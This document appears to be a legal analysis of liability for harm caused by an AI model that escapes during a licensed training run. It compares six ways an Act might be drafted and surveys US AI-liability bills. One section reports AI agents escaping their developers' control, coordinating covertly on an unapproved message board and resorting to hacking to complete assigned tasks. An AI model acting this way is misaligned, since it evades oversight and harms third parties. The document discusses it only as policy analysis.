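This does authorise the activity. Under Allen v Gulf Oil, the company would be immune from liability for the noise that any such data centre would make, however well designed. For the flood, a judge would turn to the cases on burst mains and sparks. Because the company has a power and the Act has no nuisance clause, the company is not liable if it took care, under the propositions the House of Lords approved in 1984. The company has roughly a two in three chance of winning, so the owners would probably lose their £40 million.

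The owners could argue that the Act authorised training on the company's own site, and that switching off somebody else's pumps is not training, just as authority for a railway did not cover steam engines on the Festiniog line. The company would answer that the sparks in Vaughan also did their damage outside the railway's land. The owners' better argument relies on the high hurdle that Lord Reed and Lord Hodge set in the 2024 canal case. A company can train a model without flooding anybody, so authority to flood is hardly a necessary implication. A trial judge would probably feel bound by the older cases, but the Supreme Court could depart from them, so the company's defence becomes less secure the further the case is appealed.

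The fourth version imposes a duty: "The National AI Laboratory shall train a frontier AI model and keep it up to date."

Green v Chelsea Waterworks is the closest authority, and the laboratory's chances are slightly better than the company's, perhaps three in four. The owners would answer that the waterworks had to keep its pipes full at all hours, whereas the laboratory can choose the size of its model and the computers it uses, and can halt a run that starts to go wrong. The laboratory's duty is general, like the one in Llanrwst, which did not excuse the council. If the Act had fixed a deadline and the amount of computing, the laboratory would have had fewer choices and a stronger defence.

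The laboratory would also be a public authority, so the victims could sue it under the Human Rights Act. They would argue that a few people should not bear the cost of a national programme. The judge accepted that argument about the jets at RAF Wittering. A court might award damages on that basis, but nobody could predict the amount.

Neither of these two versions protects a careless operator, which would still owe £55 million in negligence.

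### Immunity for licensees that comply

The fifth version removes the claim outright: "A licensee that complies with its licence is not liable in civil proceedings for any loss or damage that a model causes during a licensed training run."

Parliament can do this, as it did for aircraft noise, and a court would have to apply the clause even if it declared the clause incompatible with human rights. The owners would lose their £40 million. This is also the only version that could defeat claims against a careless company, because a company can follow every condition of its licence and still make a mistake that no condition covers. A judge might hold that "loss or damage" is too general to remove a claim for personal injury caused by carelessness, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

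Compliance would be the harder question. The company would have to prove it, and judges would read the immunity narrowly. If the licence also required the company to keep the public safe, the flood itself might show a breach, and the company would then lose its immunity in the only kind of case where it needed it. A judge might avoid that result by reading the immunity as depending only on procedural conditions, such as testing and reporting. The drafter should list the conditions the company must meet to keep its immunity.

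Illinois has considered a clause of this kind in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February 2026, according to PPC Land, and OpenAI supported it. The bill would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer did not cause them intentionally or recklessly, had published and followed a safety protocol, and had published a report on the model's risks. A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have contributed to a weapon of mass destruction, or have acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

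Oddly, the bill could protect the developer from claims over a much larger flood but probably not this one. Switching off the pumps would probably be a crime if a person did it, but £40 million of property damage is far below the threshold, so the developer would get no protection unless 100 people were seriously hurt. If the same system flooded a whole city, the developer could be immune, leaving the victims without a claim. The bill is probably meant to keep one catastrophe from ruining a developer, but a cap on liability would do that and still let victims recover something.

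The bill also does not deal clearly with accidents during training. The developer has to publish its risk report when it releases the model, and a system that escapes during training has not been released. A developer might still qualify in another way, for example by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models.

The bill has not passed. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page records that the Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May 2026. Illinois enacted a different law on 6 July, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that this law's safe harbour lets a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard. The term "safe harbour" is misleading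 here because the provision does not give a developer immunity when somebody sues.

### A saving clause with a fund

The last version keeps the right to sue and adds a second source of compensation: "Nothing in this Act or in a licence affects a licensee's liability to any person, and a fund financed by licensees shall compensate anyone who suffers loss from a licensed training run and cannot recover it from the licensee."

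A court would almost certainly let the owners recover their £40 million from the company. The fund would then pay the remaining £75 million, if it had enough money. Without the first half of the saving clause, the company could argue that Parliament created the fund because it expected neighbours to lose their claims.

A saving clause preserves only claims people already have. Outside this example, a judge might well decide that software cannot "escape" under Rylands. The owners would then have no strict liability claim for the clause to preserve, and the fund would have to pay all £115 million.

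The Trump America AI Act, a US Senate discussion draft of March 2026, combines a duty of care for developers with a similar general savings clause. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) warns that the clause may leave a good deal of state law in force, although the draft is meant to create a single federal rulebook. A clause that preserves "other law" should specify which laws it covers.

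The table shows what the victims would recover in each version, out of their total loss of £115 million.

| Version | Closest authority | Does the £40 million claim survive? | Confidence | Recovery if the operator took care | Recovery if it was careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licence only | Barr v Biffa | Yes | Very high | £40 million | £55 million |
| 2. Licence with a safety condition | Attorney General v Leeds | Yes | Very high, or high if the condition is softened | £40 million | £55 million |
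| 3. Named company and site | Allen for noise, Vaughan for the flood | Probably not | About two in three | Probably nothing | £55 million |
| 4. Duty on a laboratory | Green | Probably not | About three in four | Probably nothing, except under the Human Rights Act | £55 million |
| 5. Immunity for compliance | The words of the Act | No, if the licensee complied | Very high on the law, low on compliance | Nothing | Probably nothing, if it complied |
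| 6. Saving clause and fund | The words of the Act | Yes | Very high | £115 million, including £75 million from the fund | £115 million, including £60 million from the fund |

### If nobody can make training safe

A licensee could make a more ambitious argument from Viscount Dunedin's test in Farnworth, which depends on what is possible according to the scientific knowledge of the time. If no known method can reliably contain a frontier system, the licensee could say that it was unable to avoid the escape, and that Parliament knew this when it permitted training and so must have accepted such escapes.

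There is good evidence that present methods are unreliable. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that AI agents have caused security incidents after escaping their developers' control. It also reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down because he feared that a group of agents could take control of "the entire internet" within six to 12 months. The evaluation group METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and found that the agents had coordinated through an unapproved message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation, "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". On that account, the agents turned to hacking to finish the work they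 had been given.

But a licensee would have to prove that no feasible precaution would have prevented this particular escape, which is much harder than proving that no method is perfect. Amodei's warning is a prediction about the industry and does not show what one company could have done to contain one model. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the company would need evidence on whether it could have isolated its test environment better and whether closer monitoring would have picked up the agents' messages in time.

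A hypothetical example shows how the burden of proof would matter. Suppose a developer's own precautions leave a 2 per cent chance of an escape in each run, and the best feasible precautions would leave 1 per cent. Half of all escapes would then have happened even with the best precautions. The developer has to show that its escape was more likely than not to be one of those, and a half is not enough, so it loses. If the best precautions would only have reduced the chance to 1.5 per cent, three-quarters would have happened anyway, and the developer might win. Judges are wary of deciding causation from statistics alone. Nobody can yet measure these chances accurately, so a developer that bears the burden of proof will usually fail to discharge it.

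Under most versions of the Act, a court would not need to decide whether the harm was inevitable. The first version authorises no harm at all. Immunity under the fifth depends on compliance rather than inevitability, and the saving clause in the sixth makes inevitability irrelevant.

The second version answers the argument directly. If Parliament allowed training only on condition that the public stay safe, a court must assume that safe training is possible. If the engineers prove that it is impossible, the company may not train the model, and their proof does not entitle it to flood the estate. This rule was hard on Leeds, because a growing town has to get rid of its sewage. It is easier to accept for AI, because a company that cannot train a model safely can wait or train a less capable one.

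The argument is stronger for the named company and strongest for the national laboratory, which has no right to refuse. Under the test that Lord Sumption applied to the old canal outfalls, a court can imply a right to commit a tort if a body cannot perform its duty without committing it. The laboratory could rely on that test if every method of training a frontier model led to an escape. But a risk that some runs will go wrong does not mean that the laboratory cannot complete a run without harming anybody. If these two defendants succeed, it will be because the burst-main cases excuse careful bodies, not because the harm was inevitable.

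A developer would also take a risk by making this argument. It would be admitting that its system is exceptionally dangerous, which the owners would otherwise have to prove under Rylands. It would also invite a negligence claim, because a judge would want to know why it continued a run it believed nobody could control. Senator Josh Hawley has put the political version of this point to AI executives, and MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports his complaint about "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us".

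In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a model American state law, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). It would declare the training of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, a category for which American common law imposes strict liability. One of its stated reasons is that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. It would also rule out the defence that a model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. If care cannot remove a danger, liability for carelessness will leave many victims without compensation, and strict liability exists to deal with that problem. An English court should therefore want very clear words before it treats the same fact as a reason to excuse the developer.

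### The case for protecting developers that comply

Supporters of a compliance defence argue mainly that it gives developers certainty and encourages openness. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, quotes OpenAI's view that the Illinois bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, proposed in 2025, would similarly shield developers from a range of civil claims if they disclosed certain information about their systems.

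The argument about certainty is the better of the two, but it is an objection to negligence claims, not to strict liability. The argument is that a developer that has satisfied a specialist regulator cannot know what extra precaution a judge may later say it should have taken. Mr Justice Coulson made much the same argument about landfill. Under strict liability, the judge does not ask what precautions the developer should have taken. The developer can therefore follow the regulator's rules, confident that no court will rewrite them, and insure against the cost of accidents.

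The openness argument is weaker in a licensing system, because a regulator that can refuse a licence can require the information. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with legislators on AI liability bills, told Munis that the Illinois bill required very little and gave "near total protection from liability" in return. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, said that a company's state of mind is not usually relevant in law when the activity is highly dangerous. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and supported a rival bill that required developers to publish safety plans.

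Developers can also argue that a single accident might cost more than they could pay, and that fear of this would stop useful work. The nuclear industry made the same argument, and Parliament responded with a cap on liability, compulsory insurance and public money, but did not make licensees immune. A cap would also be fairer than immunity here, because it would limit the developer's bill without leaving the owners of the industrial estate to pay it.

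### The case for keeping strict liability

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of its model law, argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is "locked inside" a few laboratories. The owners of the estate would have this problem, because the company holds the records of the training run.

The Institute for Law & AI, in a commentary on an earlier Californian bill, adds the economists' argument that companies will do too much of an activity if other people bear part of its cost. It wants strict liability as well as safety regulation, because regulators cannot foresee every precaution. This also answers US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who prefer liability to new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports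 that Bessent told Congress the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build". An Act like the fifth version would give the public the rules without the liability. If regulators miss things and companies sometimes cannot pay, it makes sense to have both.

Two proposals in Congress differ on this point. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*), and Stanciuc adds that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy, depends on fault. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would be liable if they did not put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that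 an agent could hack. On the facts of the flood, the owners could recover under an Act like Trahan's but not under one like Hawley and Murphy's, because the company had taken care.

A rule based on fault has advantages once a model is on the market. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, points out that both the developer and the business using a model influence what it does, and there are few precedents for dividing the blame. Making the developer pay for everything would weaken the user's reason to be careful. The Future of Life Institute's model law comes close to doing this by exempting users and making all the developers who contributed to a model jointly liable. It would also make a developer that publishes a model's weights strictly liable, for five years, for foreseeable catastrophes caused by versions others made from the model.

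During a training run, these objections mostly disappear. No customer is using the system, so the company has nobody to share the blame with. The company chose the run, controls the computers and expects to profit from the result. It can also insure against accidents much more easily than its neighbours can insure against a danger they know nothing about. For accidents in training, the case for strict liability is therefore stronger than the case against it. The best counterargument is that liability could be ruinous, but that concerns how much the company should have to pay, not whether it should be strictly liable.

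The American proposals still do not cover serious harm that falls short of catastrophe. The model law applies only to catastrophes, such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, and to significant disruption of critical infrastructure, which probably would not include the pumps of one industrial estate. According to CNA, Anthropic's draft bill has similar limits and would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A British Act that copied these thresholds would not cover a £115 million flood, so judges would have to decide the claim using cases about water mains.

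### What the drafter has to decide

A drafter who leaves any of the following points open is leaving them to a judge.

1. Whether a licence authorises harm. A clause providing that a licence does not make lawful anything that would otherwise be a tort would settle the matter in the neighbours' favour. If Parliament wants the opposite result, it should name the claims it is removing.
2. Whether a careful developer pays. The Act should state whether a licensee is liable "whether or not it was careless". Words that merely preserve liability for nuisance may not be enough if the Act imposes a duty.
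3. What has to happen before anyone can claim. Because software may not count as a thing that escapes, an Act that only saves existing claims might save nothing. The drafter could make the licensee liable for harm that a system causes during a licensed run, whether or not anything tangible left the site.
4. Which losses count. Rylands would cover the £40 million of damage to land but probably not the £15 million of injuries, and a drafter who thinks that wrong has to list personal injury expressly. Lost trade is a harder choice, because it can spread a long way from the accident, and a limit on distance or amount might be sensible.
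5. What compliance achieves. It could be a complete defence, a protection from fines, or only evidence of care. If it is a defence, the Act should say which conditions matter and who has to prove that the licensee met them.
6. How strict the safety condition is. An absolute condition defeats a plea of impossibility. Adding "so far as is reasonably practicable" makes the condition easier to obey but gives the licensee something to argue about after an accident.
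7. Who can stop a run. Parliament could leave injunctions to the courts, which would weigh the effect on the regulator's scheme as in the canal case, or let only the regulator halt training and limit neighbours to damages.
8. Where the money comes from. The Act could cap the licensee's liability, require insurance up to the cap and create a fund for losses above it. If there is a cap but no fund, the neighbours bear the rest, and Parliament should decide that openly.
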